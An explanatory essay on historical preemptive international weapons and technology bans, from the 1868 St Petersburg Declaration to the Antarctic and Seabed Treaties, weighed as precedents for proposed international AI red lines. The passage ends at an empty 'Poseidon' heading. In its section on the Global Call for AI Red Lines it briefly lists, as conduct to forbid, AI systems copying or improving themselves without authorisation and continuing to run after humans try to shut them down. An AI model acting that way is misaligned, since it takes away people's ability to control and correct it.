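# Preemptive international bans on emerging technologies as precedents for AI red lines

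## What is a preemptive ban, and why is it cited for AI?

A preemptive ban is an international prohibition that states agree on before a technology is widely used. Some scholars call this ex ante regulation. The first modern example dates from 1868, when governments meeting in St Petersburg renounced small explosive bullets. Later attempts dealt with nuclear weapons in orbit, weather modification as a weapon, and lasers built to blind. Outside the military, governments have tried to stop human cloning and heritable genome editing (changing the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm in ways that later generations inherit). They have also tried to restrict geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) and gene drives (genetic elements engineered to spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance allows).

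Preemptive bans are rare. Leins (2020), in *Disarmament*, observes that people have developed and used almost every weapon well before lawyers or ethicists could think about it. States prohibited biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and landmines only years after their first use. Leins gives the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as the prominent exception. Campaigners who want international limits on AI therefore have few precedents to cite, so the facts of each one matter a good deal.

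### Three stages of a technology

"Before wide use" covers three different situations. In the first, the technology is not yet possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty published in November, would impose a ban at this stage by having its parties promise not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. The draft acknowledges that nobody knows when further progress would produce such a system, so its first article also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" it. Any ban on a technology that does not yet exist faces the same difficulty. Because nobody knows exactly which advance would make the technology possible, the ban has to cover some work that people are already doing to be sure of preventing it.

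A technology may also be possible but not fielded, meaning engineers have a prototype or a laboratory result but no army or company relies on it. Blinding lasers were at this stage in 1995, when they were "on the cusp of full-scale production and deployment", according to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to diplomats. Other technologies are fielded but rare, as explosive bullets were in 1868. Their designers had meant them for use against ammunition wagons, but by 1867 a newer version also burst on soft targets, including people.

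*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, by the defence analysts Scharre and Lamberth (2022), argues that banning a weapon early makes agreement easier in some ways and harder in others. A state gives up nothing its forces already depend on, and fewer of its officials have a stake in defending the weapon. But nobody knows yet how useful the weapon would be, and governments hesitate to give up a capability of unknown value. There is also no proof yet that the weapon is harmful. When delegates at The Hague discussed gas shells in 1899, the American admiral Alfred Thayer Mahan objected that no one could yet show them to be inhumane, since no one had developed them.

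The boundaries between the stages are unclear, and one text can cover technologies at more than one stage. A second declaration of 1899 banned dropping explosives from balloons, which already existed, and by "other new methods of a similar nature", which covered aeroplanes four years before the first powered flight.

### What each legal form binds anyone to do

The titles of these instruments do not reliably show whether they are legally binding. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 is therefore a treaty that binds the states that joined it, while the United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning of 2005 is not a treaty and is not legally binding.

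A protocol here is a treaty that supplements an earlier one. A state can join the parent convention without joining the protocol. The ban on blinding lasers is Protocol IV to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons.

A UN declaration is a statement that the General Assembly adopts by resolution. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word "declaration" to show that they intend to state aspirations, not create obligations. Some declarations gain legal force over time. Parts of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, may have become binding as customary law, although its drafters did not intend it to be binding.

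A decision by a treaty's members looks weaker still. The parties to a large convention meet every year or two and adopt decisions on how to carry it out. These decisions do not normally create new legal duties unless the convention gives the meeting that power, and they tend to "invite" or "urge" governments to act. They can still have indirect legal effects, because the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements among the parties about its meaning. The members of the Convention on Biological Diversity have dealt with geoengineering and gene drives through such decisions.

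A scientists' moratorium is a promise or an appeal by researchers to suspend some kind of work for a set time or until stated conditions are met. It does not bind states, and whether it has any effect depends on employers, funders, journal editors and, ultimately, national lawmakers, who can withhold support or permission from researchers who ignore it.

For the binding forms, four more terms matter:

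- Signature usually does not bind a state to the treaty, but obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.
- Ratification is the act by which a state that has signed consents to be bound, usually after approval at home.
- Withdrawal follows the terms of the treaty; if the treaty has no such terms, a state may leave only where the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then on twelve months' notice.
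- Customary law consists of rules that states follow in practice and regard as legally required, and it binds even states that have not ratified the relevant treaty, as the International Committee of the Red Cross explains in *Customary international humanitarian law*.

Scharre and Lamberth surveyed attempts at arms control from antiquity to the New START nuclear treaty of 2011 and concluded that whether an agreement is legally binding has little or no bearing on its success. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War and on bombing undefended cities in the Second. By contrast, members of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement set up in 1985, have kept to limits on exporting the means to make chemical and biological weapons. The conclusion deserves some caution because nearly every entry in the survey is a binding rule and there are only a handful of informal successes.

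### The cases

The table lists the main cases. "Stage" is a judgement about the state of the technology in the year given, and "inspection" means that outsiders have a right to visit and look.

| Instrument and subject | Year | Form | Stage at the time | Binds its parties? | Inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg Declaration: explosive bullets | 1868 | Declaration drafted as a treaty | Fielded but rare | Yes, in wars among themselves | No |
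| Hague declaration: bombing from balloons | 1899 | Declaration drafted as a treaty | Balloons possible, barely used as bombers; aeroplanes not yet possible | Yes, for five years | No |
| Hague declaration: gas shells | 1899 | Declaration drafted as a treaty | Possible, not fielded | Yes | No |
| Antarctic Treaty: military activity in Antarctica | 1959 | Treaty | Possible, weapons not fielded there | Yes | Yes |
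| Outer Space Treaty: nuclear weapons in orbit | 1967 | Treaty | Possible, not fielded | Yes | Visits on the Moon; none in orbit |
| Seabed Treaty: nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 1971 | Treaty | Possible, not fielded | Yes | Observation, and inspection by agreement |
| ENMOD: environmental modification as a weapon | 1977 | Treaty | Mostly not yet possible; cloud seeding already used | Yes | No; complaints go to the UN Security Council |
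| CCW Protocol IV: blinding lasers | 1995 | Protocol | Possible, not fielded | Yes | No |
| Council of Europe biomedicine convention: heritable genome changes | 1997 | Regional treaty | Not yet practicable in humans | Yes | No |
| UN Declaration on Human Cloning | 2005 | UN declaration | Not yet practicable in humans | No | No |
| Biodiversity Convention: geoengineering | 2010 | Decision of a treaty's members | Possible, tried on a small scale | No | No |
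| Biodiversity Convention: gene drives | 2018 | Decision of a treaty's members | Possible in the laboratory, not released | No | No |
| Call for a pause on heritable genome editing | 2019 | Scientists' moratorium | First births in 2018 | No | No |

Only the Antarctic Treaty gives its members a broad right to on-site inspection. Such rights are uncommon in arms control generally. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major post-war agreements outside the nuclear field with verification requirements: the Chemical Weapons Convention and the now abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The count presumably treats the Antarctic Treaty as a nuclear agreement or leaves it out. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states need some way to see whether a rival complies, and that their own satellites and intelligence services are sometimes enough.

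### The precedents that AI campaigners name

An AI red line is a use or behaviour of AI that an international agreement would forbid outright. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, presented in September 2025 at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, did much to popularise the phrase. The French Center for AI Safety started the call with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed it at the outset. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

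The organisers divide red lines into two groups. Red lines on uses constrain what people do with AI, such as giving an AI system nuclear launch authority or deploying one that lets users believe they are talking to a human. Red lines on behaviours constrain what AI systems can do, such as copying or significantly improving themselves without human authorisation, or continuing to run after humans have lost control and want to shut them down. The campaign endorses no particular list and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its examples are also at different stages of development. Chatbots that can pass for human already exist, so a rule against undisclosed ones would hardly be preemptive.

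The text of the call cites no historical precedent. The precedents appear in the accompanying answers to common questions, under the question whether international red lines are even possible. In September 2025 the organisers named five there:

- the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1970)
- the Biological Weapons Convention (1975)
- the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987)
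- the UN Declaration on Human Cloning (2005)
- the High Seas Treaty (2025), on conservation in international waters

By mid-2026, the website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had added the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Mine Ban Treaty and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons.

Human cloning is the only entry on both this list and the table, and the only case on the list where states acted before the technology existed. Five nuclear powers had tested weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and the treaty let them keep those weapons. Governments had run biological weapons programmes for decades before they agreed to give them up. The chemicals that the Montreal Protocol phased out were already in refrigerators and spray cans across the world. Chemical weapons and landmines had already killed very large numbers of people, and the High Seas Treaty does not ban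 a technology. On cloning, states failed to agree on a treaty and settled, in a divided vote, for a declaration without legal force. The organisers credit it with establishing "a crucial global norm", which may be right, but they cite this non-binding declaration to support the claim that humanity has repeatedly made binding rules.

The two Cold War treaties on the list do support the fairly modest lesson the organisers draw from them, that rivals who distrust each other can still agree to forgo dangerous things. They do not show that states will forgo a technology before they know what it is worth, which is the harder part for AI systems that nobody has yet built. The superintelligence draft has the same gap, since it cites the wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for banning something that does not exist.

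A reader of the original announcement raised a different objection, that the Biological Weapons Convention has no means of verification and that the Soviet Union violated it. An organiser replied that the team knew this history and had therefore written enforcement and verification into the call.

More oddly, the list omits the Outer Space Treaty and the ban on blinding lasers, though both are binding, preemptive and largely intact. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had seen their value a decade earlier. Human Rights Watch built its whole 2015 case for a ban on such weapons around the laser protocol.

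### Did the ban do anything?

If a ban is in force and nobody has broken it, the ban may have worked, or nobody may have wanted the technology. To tell these apart for each case in the table, it helps to ask whether the technology would have spread without the ban and, if so, whether the ban or something else held states back.

No state has used blinding lasers in war, including states outside the protocol that bans them, but it is hard to tell whether the ban is the reason. Human Rights Watch suggests that the stigma of the ban "may have contributed". Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, accepts the same record but attributes it to how little states gave up. They may still use lasers for aiming, even if someone goes blind as a side effect, and they may still dazzle an enemy temporarily, which often achieves the same military purpose.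 The restraint of states outside the protocol is consistent with both explanations, since they could have been influenced by the stigma or simply had no use for the weapon.

Scharre and Lamberth rate every arms treaty in the table from 1959 to 1995 as successful, but they count a treaty as successful when states show restraint. They also note that most successful bans concern weapons that were not especially effective. A treaty banning a useless weapon would count as successful by this measure, so the ratings do not settle whether bans cause restraint.

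The second question arises even when demand for a weapon is clear. The mere threat of poison gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which worsen their vision and aim. Most states have nonetheless refrained from using gas in battle since 1925, so lack of interest cannot fully explain their restraint. Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of this restraint to fear of retaliation in kind, which would operate even without a treaty. They add that the United States and the Soviet Union held back from neutron bombs without any agreement.

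The informative cases are those where some state had a programme to give up, or where the technology became more attractive after the ban. The earliest is bombing from the air. In 1899 this meant bombing from balloons that drifted with the wind, so the great powers gave up almost nothing by prohibiting it for five years. By the time they met again in 1907, several had begun to see what aircraft might do.

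## How did the first attempts fare, from explosive bullets to aerial bombing?

The diplomats who banned bombing from balloons in 1899 modeled the ban on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, a treaty about explosive bullets. Russia invented the explosive bullet in 1863. According to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, a short historical note, the Russian government did not want to use the newer version that burst on soft targets, or let another country benefit from it, so it proposed that states give it up together.

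The preamble to the ICRC's text of the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* states that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling as many soldiers as possible is enough to achieve it. On this reasoning, a weapon that uselessly worsens the suffering of disabled soldiers, or makes their death inevitable, goes beyond that aim and is therefore contrary to humanity. The parties accordingly renounced any projectile under 400 grammes that explodes or carries inflammable material, a weight limit that exempted artillery shells.

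The promise held only in wars among the parties, and it lapsed as soon as an outsider joined either side. Percy and Renic (2025), in the *International Affairs* article *A matter of time*, trace this restriction to Britain, which relied on advanced weapons to make up for a small army. The clause left Britain free to fire explosive bullets in colonial wars. Percy and Renic describe all 19 parties as European, but Gasser (1993), in *A look at the Declaration of St. Petersburg of 1868*, lists Persia among the 17 signatories and says Baden and Brazil joined in 1869. This hardly affects Percy and Renic's point, since the peoples Britain fought in its colonies had no part in the treaty.

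Within those limits, the ban has done well. Percy and Renic judge that it has gone mostly unchallenged, and its reasoning spread beyond its members. The United States did not sign in 1868, yet Davis's *Rules of War on Land*, a memorandum for the American delegates to the 1907 Hague conference, gives the explosive bullet as an example of a forbidden projectile. States gave up little, however, because an ordinary bullet already disables a soldier, which is all the preamble allows a bullet to do.

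### Expanding bullets

By the 1890s Britain had a bullet that did similar damage without exploding. The army's new rifle fired a narrow, hard-jacketed bullet that often passed straight through people. Workers at the Dum Dum arsenal near Calcutta therefore made a version with some of the lead core exposed at the tip, so it widened on impact. Britain was already using this bullet when the first Hague Peace Conference met in 1899, so the conference's ban on such bullets was not preemptive. It is, however, the best-documented case of an early ban helping to produce a later one.

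*The Peace Conference at the Hague*, an American delegate's account from 1900, gives the British defence at length. Sir John Ardagh told the conference that old musket balls had measured 20 millimetres across and the new bullet only 8. In one small war in India, a man hit five times by such bullets had still walked to a British hospital. Ardagh also said that no one had objected to the older bullets on humanitarian grounds. This point has some merit. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European land force commanders, notes that the soft lead bullets used before the mid-nineteenth century also tended to deform and expand on impact. Ardagh's other argument was openly racist. He claimed that wounded soldiers in "civilised" wars would stop and wait for help, but a "savage" would keep coming.

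The committee voted for the ban by twenty to two, with Britain and the United States against. The American delegate, Captain Crozier, had proposed a broader ban on any bullet that wounds more cruelly than necessary to disable a soldier. The committee did not vote on his proposal and kept its own text, which defined the forbidden bullets by how they are built.

Britain seems to have cared about more than its freedom to use the bullet. On 8 July the committee's reporter, Jonkheer van Karnebeek, met the British delegates privately and suggested attaching the rule to the 1868 treaty. This would have let Britain go on using dum-dums in colonial wars, which that treaty did not cover. Lord Pauncefote still refused, objecting that the text condemned a bullet that British experts considered lawful.

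The 1868 St Petersburg Declaration had been causing Britain trouble for some time. When members of Parliament complained about the dum-dum bullet in 1898, the government could answer that it did not explode, but according to Percy and Renic, the charge of ignoring the declaration's spirit was harder to rebut. At The Hague, the president of the commission examining the bullets told the British that the new wording was close to language they had approved in 1868. Other delegations backed the ban because they expected it to hurt mainly Britain. Britain nevertheless joined on 30 August 1907, as its *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907) records. Percy and Renic argue that it did so because the damage to its reputation outweighed the objections of officers who still wanted the bullet.

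### Gas shells

The declaration on gas was preemptive, and it failed in the first major war that tested it. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* banned its parties from using projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. It passed with one vote against, cast by Captain (later Admiral) Mahan, according to a US Army history held by the Combined Arms Research Library.

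In a speech reprinted by the U.S. Naval Institute (1927), Mahan opposed the ban on gas shells because nobody could yet show that they were cruel or indecisive, and because a country that might have to fight should not hastily give up a weapon it could later use to good effect. He also did not see why gas was worse than sinking a ship at night and drowning four or five hundred sailors. Mahan also told the conference that people have always called new weapons barbarous and then adopted them, a remark that *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) uses as an epigraph.

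Germany was a party to the declaration. In April 1915 its troops released a cloud of gas from cylinders at Ypres, in Belgium. In May a member of the British Parliament asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. The minister, Tennant, conceded that the declaration covered only projectiles, but said its drafters had obviously meant to prohibit the spread of gas (Hansard, 1915). Allied opinion took the same view, and the American magazine Literary Digest reported almost universal condemnation in *Moral Aspects of Asphyxiation* (1915).

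Better drafting would probably not have saved the ban. A wartime document of the AEF, the American army in France, describes how armies moved from cylinders to delivering gas with their ordinary weapons, including shells. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Germany had broken the rule because it expected gas to end the war quickly. Mahan had such a situation in mind in 1899, in which a state finds that the weapon it renounced might be decisive.

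### Bombs from the air

States let the balloon declaration expire before anyone breached it. In 1899 a sub-committee had voted for a permanent ban on dropping explosives from balloons "or similar new machines", but Crozier then persuaded the full committee to limit it to five years. *The Peace Conference at the Hague* explains that balloons were so inaccurate that their bombs might hit people who had nothing to do with the war, with no benefit to the attacker, but that a permanent ban would also have covered any better machines invented later.

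Other votes at the same conference show how little the great powers were willing to give up. Delegates rejected a ban on new high explosives by twelve votes to nine, and nobody voted to freeze the design of field guns. Nine states favoured a ban on automatic rifles, which inventors had developed but no army had adopted. Six opposed it and six abstained, so the committee left the question to governments. Crozier pointed out that Russia was the only great power willing to accept limits on improvements that would make its forces more effective.

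France, Germany, Italy, Russia, Japan and Austria-Hungary all accepted the five-year balloon ban, but Britain did not, according to the list of parties on the page *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database. The ban expired on 4 September 1905. When the conference met again in 1907, France, Germany and Italy opposed the ban, mainly because each had made progress in aeronautics, according to a 1910 analysis by the lawyer Arthur Kuhn that Percy and Renic cite. Britain now wanted the ban because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy.

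The 1907 conference produced a renewed declaration. The *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons*, which Britain published in its Treaty Series in 1910, was to run until the close of a third peace conference. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* explains that the declaration is formally still in force because that conference never met. But Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join, and the declaration applied only between parties, so it did not cover a war between Britain and Germany.

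The delegates who had wanted a permanent ban instead got a phrase added to another treaty. The Hague rules on land warfare already prohibited attacks on undefended towns, and the conference added "by whatever means" to cover attacks from the air. This protection was limited because, as Davis had explained in his memorandum, a town stops being undefended once enemy forces hold it or anyone tries to defend it. He wrote that inhabitants who want to be safe should then move their families out.

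In November 1911, during a war with the Ottoman Empire, an Italian pilot carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane. Italy broke neither balloon declaration, since the first had expired and Italy had not joined the second. By the end of the First World War, all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

Governments made two further attempts between the wars. A 1922 conference in Washington set up a commission of jurists, which produced the Hague Rules of Air Warfare in 1923. Article 22 would have prohibited bombing meant to terrorise civilians, destroy private property of no military character or injure non-combatants, but governments never adopted the rules. At the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932–34, the United States proposed abolishing bombers altogether. Other states rejected this, partly because civil aircraft could also have military uses. In the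 Second World War the major powers bombed cities on a vast scale, using aircraft that could not reliably hit a military target without also hitting the homes around it.

### Judging a ban twice

Percy and Renic accept most of this history but draw a hopeful conclusion from it. They argue that a ban should be judged both on whether it restrained the weapon it named and on whether later lawmakers built on it. They point out that lawmakers usually borrow wording and analogies from earlier agreements, so even a ban that fails can supply material for a better one. They extend the argument to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, whose supporters drew on the memory of poison gas.

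Bullets give the argument its best support, because the documents show how the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 was used against Britain. Watts also traces the general rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering back to the declaration. That rule now binds all states, although they have never agreed on what it means in practice. But the declaration was a success by the first judgement too, so it shows that a ban that works can lead to others, which is a weaker claim than the one Percy and Renic make about failures.

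Gas is a fairer test. Percy and Renic cite the political scientist Richard Price, who argues that the norm against gas survived the First World War because the 1899 declaration had already brought gas under legal control. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention went further, banning the production and possession of chemical weapons as well as their use, and setting up an inspectorate. The Hoover Institution presents the convention as the point where the law gained real reach. But the war itself could explain why the norm survived and the law grew stronger. After 1915 nobody could repeat Mahan's objection that the cruelty of gas was unproven. Even without the 1899 declaration, states might well have banned gas after such a war, as they later banned landmines after seeing their effects, with no earlier ban in place.

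Percy and Renic give several signs that the early rules on bombing continued to have influence. When French aircraft bombed German factories in 1915, France felt obliged to justify the attack by saying that the factories made poison gas. The League of Nations invoked the 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s. In 1963, a Tokyo court treated those rules as customary law in its judgment on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1977, states agreed on formal rules for air attacks on land targets in an addition to the Geneva Conventions.

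Most of these are cases of people justifying or condemning a bombing, and none shows that a bombing was called off. The 1899 conference had banned all bombing from the air, while the 1977 rules, which came 78 years later, allow it but restrict what an attacker may aim at. Only the early law's concern for civilians survived, and even that is often ignored. Boillot (2025), in *Ending the Normalisation of Civilian Harm from Explosive Weapons*, blames a recent rise in civilian deaths from bombing and shelling largely on warring parties' disregard for the law. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, adds that conventionally armed missiles and drones are still largely unregulated.

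The second judgement is also very hard for a ban to fail. If a ban has led to nothing so far, its defenders can always say that it may still lead to something. Percy and Renic come close to this when they write that early efforts "almost always have some value", though they concede that later law may get worse as well as better. To make the judgement meaningful, one would have to show that lawmakers used the earlier text and that it changed what a state did. The dum-dum case comes close to meeting both conditions. The bombing case meets only the first, and the early rules did very little for people bombed between 1911 and 1945.

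By 1907 military aircraft were no longer a remote prospect, and France, Germany and Italy refused to ban bombing from the air partly for that reason. This is some evidence against Renic's argument, in a separate blog post on autonomous weapons, that the best time to attempt a ban is likely to be when a battle-ready version seems imminent.

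## How were Antarctica and the seabed kept free of weapons?

At St Petersburg and The Hague, diplomats tried to ban particular weapons from any war among the parties. During the Cold War, governments found it easier to ban weapons from particular places. They did this for Antarctica in 1959 and the ocean floor in 1971, and in between they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Under such bans, states can keep, build and improve weapons as long as they don't put them in the prohibited area, where usually nobody has yet put any.

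### The bargain over Antarctica

By the 1950s Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom each claimed part of Antarctica. The Argentine, Chilean and British claims overlapped, and the former State Department official William Muntean writes in *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, a paper for the think tank CSIS, that violence among the three was becoming more likely. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims, but both held that they had grounds to make one. The United States and Russia still maintain this "basis of claim", according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023).

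Scientists from twelve countries, including both superpowers, worked in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme of 1957–58. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) recounts how President Eisenhower used this cooperation as the starting point for a diplomatic settlement. In May 1958 the United States invited the other eleven countries to Washington, and all twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959.

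The treaty leaves territorial claims unsettled. Under Article IV, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Antarctic Treaty Text*, no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force, and nothing a state does in Antarctica during that time counts for or against any claim. Because this freeze meant the seven claimants could no longer police the land they claimed, they wanted a weapons ban to ensure that nobody would use it to threaten their home countries. CSIS explains that they therefore insisted on two further articles.

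Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Article V prohibits nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Armed forces may still fly in supplies or support research, and a nuclear reactor may power a station. The treaty applies south of 60 degrees south, but Article VI, in the United Nations text, preserves every state's existing rights on the high seas there, so the treaty does not close those waters to warships.

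### What the inspectors found

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty allows the consultative parties to inspect any station, installation or piece of equipment in Antarctica at any time. They may also inspect ships and aircraft where these load or unload, and observe from the air. Consultative parties are the states that earn a vote in the treaty's meetings by doing substantial research in Antarctica. Of the 58 parties counted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research Vessels and Scientific Leadership in Antarctica*, 29 are consultative.

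The American negotiator, Herman Phleger, told the Senate that inspections would protect the parties and give them practice for later arms treaties. Moscow was rejecting inspection elsewhere at the time. Phleger wanted each country to be able to inspect alone because the United States had found joint inspections difficult during the Korean War. Press and McGee credit the Antarctic precedent with opening the way to inspection under later treaties, including the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

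New Zealand made the first inspection in 1963, at two stations run by its ally the United States. The United States followed in 1964, visiting sites that included two Soviet ones. Secretary of State Dean Rusk instructed his inspectors to remember that every state active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative there. By early 2024 the parties had carried out 60 inspections, according to CSIS. The United States had made 17 of them, and the United Kingdom had visited the most sites, 138. Russia had taken part in only two, both jointly with the United States in 2012, and China had conducted one in 1990 and another in 2015.

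In 2020 Muntean led an American team to South Korean, Italian and Chinese stations on the Ross Sea. The team had access to every part of each station and found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. Military personnel were present at the Italian and South Korean stations, but the team reported no violations of the rules on peaceful use. Australian inspectors visited six sites that season, including two Chinese facilities and a Russian station, and also found that everything they saw complied, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020*.

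These findings are good evidence that nobody is running a military base or a test site, since a crew could not hide either at short notice, but they are weaker evidence about smaller things. The Americans gave the stations about 36 hours' warning in 2020, and Press and McGee write that most stations get some notice, for safety. Because of bad weather and high costs, inspectors rarely reach many stations and have never reached some. Molodezhnaya, the Russian station that the Australians visited, had last been inspected on the ground in 1983.

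The treaty also requires states to give advance notice of their expeditions, their stations and any military personnel or equipment they bring, but many do not. By 2023 only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none from 2017 to 2022, and almost no party reports its military personnel and equipment.

### The negotiations over the seabed

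As engineers learned to work on the ocean floor in the 1960s, governments began to worry that someone would put missiles there. In August 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed reserving the seabed for peaceful purposes. The disarmament committee in Geneva took up the military side of the question. In March 1969 President Nixon told the American delegation there that a treaty could "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", according to *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

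The Soviet Union presented its draft on the day of Nixon's message. It would have banned all military uses of the seabed more than 12 miles from shore and opened every installation there to inspection, provided the inspecting state allowed the same in return. The Soviet negotiators took the inspection terms from the Outer Space Treaty's rules for visits on the Moon. In May the United States offered a narrower draft that banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, but its ban began 3 miles from shore.

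The United States objected to full demilitarisation partly because it would have been hard to verify. Unlike the Moon, the seabed included areas where many states claimed national jurisdiction, and companies and scientists were already working there. Inspecting all this activity for every kind of weapon would have been close to impossible. The Soviet draft would also have outlawed the fixed surveillance systems that the United States used on the ocean floor to track submarines and considered essential to its defence. This may be part of the reason the broader ban appealed to Moscow.

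The United States and the Soviet Union submitted a joint draft in October 1969. It kept the American limit on what the treaty would ban and the Soviet limit on where the ban would apply. According to the record of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, the Soviet delegate defended the 12-mile line by pointing out that nearly all coastal states had territorial waters no wider than that. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Preventing an arms race on the sea-bed* (1975) explains that the ban also covers launching installations and other structures built for such weapons. After three revisions, the General Assembly approved the treaty in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2. It opened for signature in February 1971 and took effect in May 1972.

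Article III of the Seabed Treaty lets any party observe what others do on the seabed, as long as the observation does not interfere with legitimate activities. A state that suspects a violation is expected to consult the other government first, then cooperate with other parties on further checks, and go to the UN Security Council as a last resort. Smaller states doubted that they could observe anything at the bottom of the ocean, so the treaty allows them to ask another state for help.

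### What each side gave up

The United States argued that this light verification system would be enough. It said that any seabed structure able to handle nuclear weapons would be large and elaborate, so others would notice its construction. A state would also need many such structures, since one or two would not be worth violating a treaty for.

The argument is persuasive, but it also shows why few people wanted the weapon. A seabed missile that is easy to find is also easy to attack. Both superpowers already had submarines that carried nuclear missiles and could move and hide, so a fixed launcher would have done the same job less safely. Neither side gave up a weapon its navy was relying on. The treaty did not cover submarines, and the Americans kept their surveillance systems. The Soviet Union gave up its more ambitious proposal, and the United States accepted a wider coastal zone, which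 put less of the seabed under the ban.

The parties to the Seabed Treaty met in 1977, 1983 and 1989 to review it and declared it effective each time. No state had put nuclear weapons on the seabed, but the ease of putting them on submarines instead would explain that about as well as the treaty does.

Countries also gave up little militarily in Antarctica, because the continent is remote and extremely expensive to supply. Nuclear testing is the most likely exception, since nuclear powers preferred remote test sites and the countries nearest Antarctica were worried about testing there. The larger concessions were political. Countries with territorial claims agreed not to enforce them, and the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors at its stations, probably because it had little to hide there. Three countries were close to fighting over territory, while nobody had started an arms race, so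 the treaty is more likely to have prevented a territorial conflict than an arms race.

### Dual-use stations and deadlocked meetings

Antarctica has become more useful to armed forces since 1959, mainly because of satellites. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, reports that four of China's five stations can serve as reference stations for BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. A reference station is a receiver at a precisely known position, which lets operators measure and correct errors in the satellites' signals. These corrections are useful for missiles as well as for ships and research teams. The fifth station, Qinling, which opened in 2024, was planned with a satellite ground station that might also intercept Australian and New Zealand communications and collect data on rocket launches. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), published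 by the Polish research institute OSW, also concludes that China's Antarctic facilities are important to its rivalry with the United States in space.

An inspector can see an antenna but usually cannot tell who uses the data. It is also unclear whether such equipment violates the treaty. Article I prohibits military "measures", and CSIS points out that American, Russian and European navigation systems raise the same questions as BeiDou. An interpretation strict enough to prohibit the Chinese equipment might prohibit other countries' equipment too.

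In January 2026 the United States carried out its first inspection in six years. *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) describes it as a surprise visit meant to answer questions about possible threats to national security. The inspectors went to Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations, and the other parties welcomed their report at the annual meeting in Hiroshima in May, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). The visit eased doubts about American commitment. The South African news outlet Daily Maverick (2025) had reported that the United States submitted no discussion papers at the 2025 meeting in Milan, after contributing more than a tenth of the main papers the year before.

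The Hiroshima meeting did badly on other matters. China and Russia opposed special protection for emperor penguins despite overwhelming majority support for it, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026). Canada, Belarus and Turkey failed to gain consultative status. Daily Maverick (2026) had reported before the decision that Ukraine was blocking Belarus while China and Russia were blocking Canada. Secrecy, a long-standing complaint about these closed meetings, eased somewhat. The treaty's secretariat published the minutes in under a month, possibly a record, according to Walters' *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (2026).

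These disputes were not about weapons, but they matter to the weapons ban because every decision needs the agreement of all 29 consultative parties. If the parties cannot agree about penguins, they are unlikely to agree on which satellite equipment counts as military.

### Poseidon

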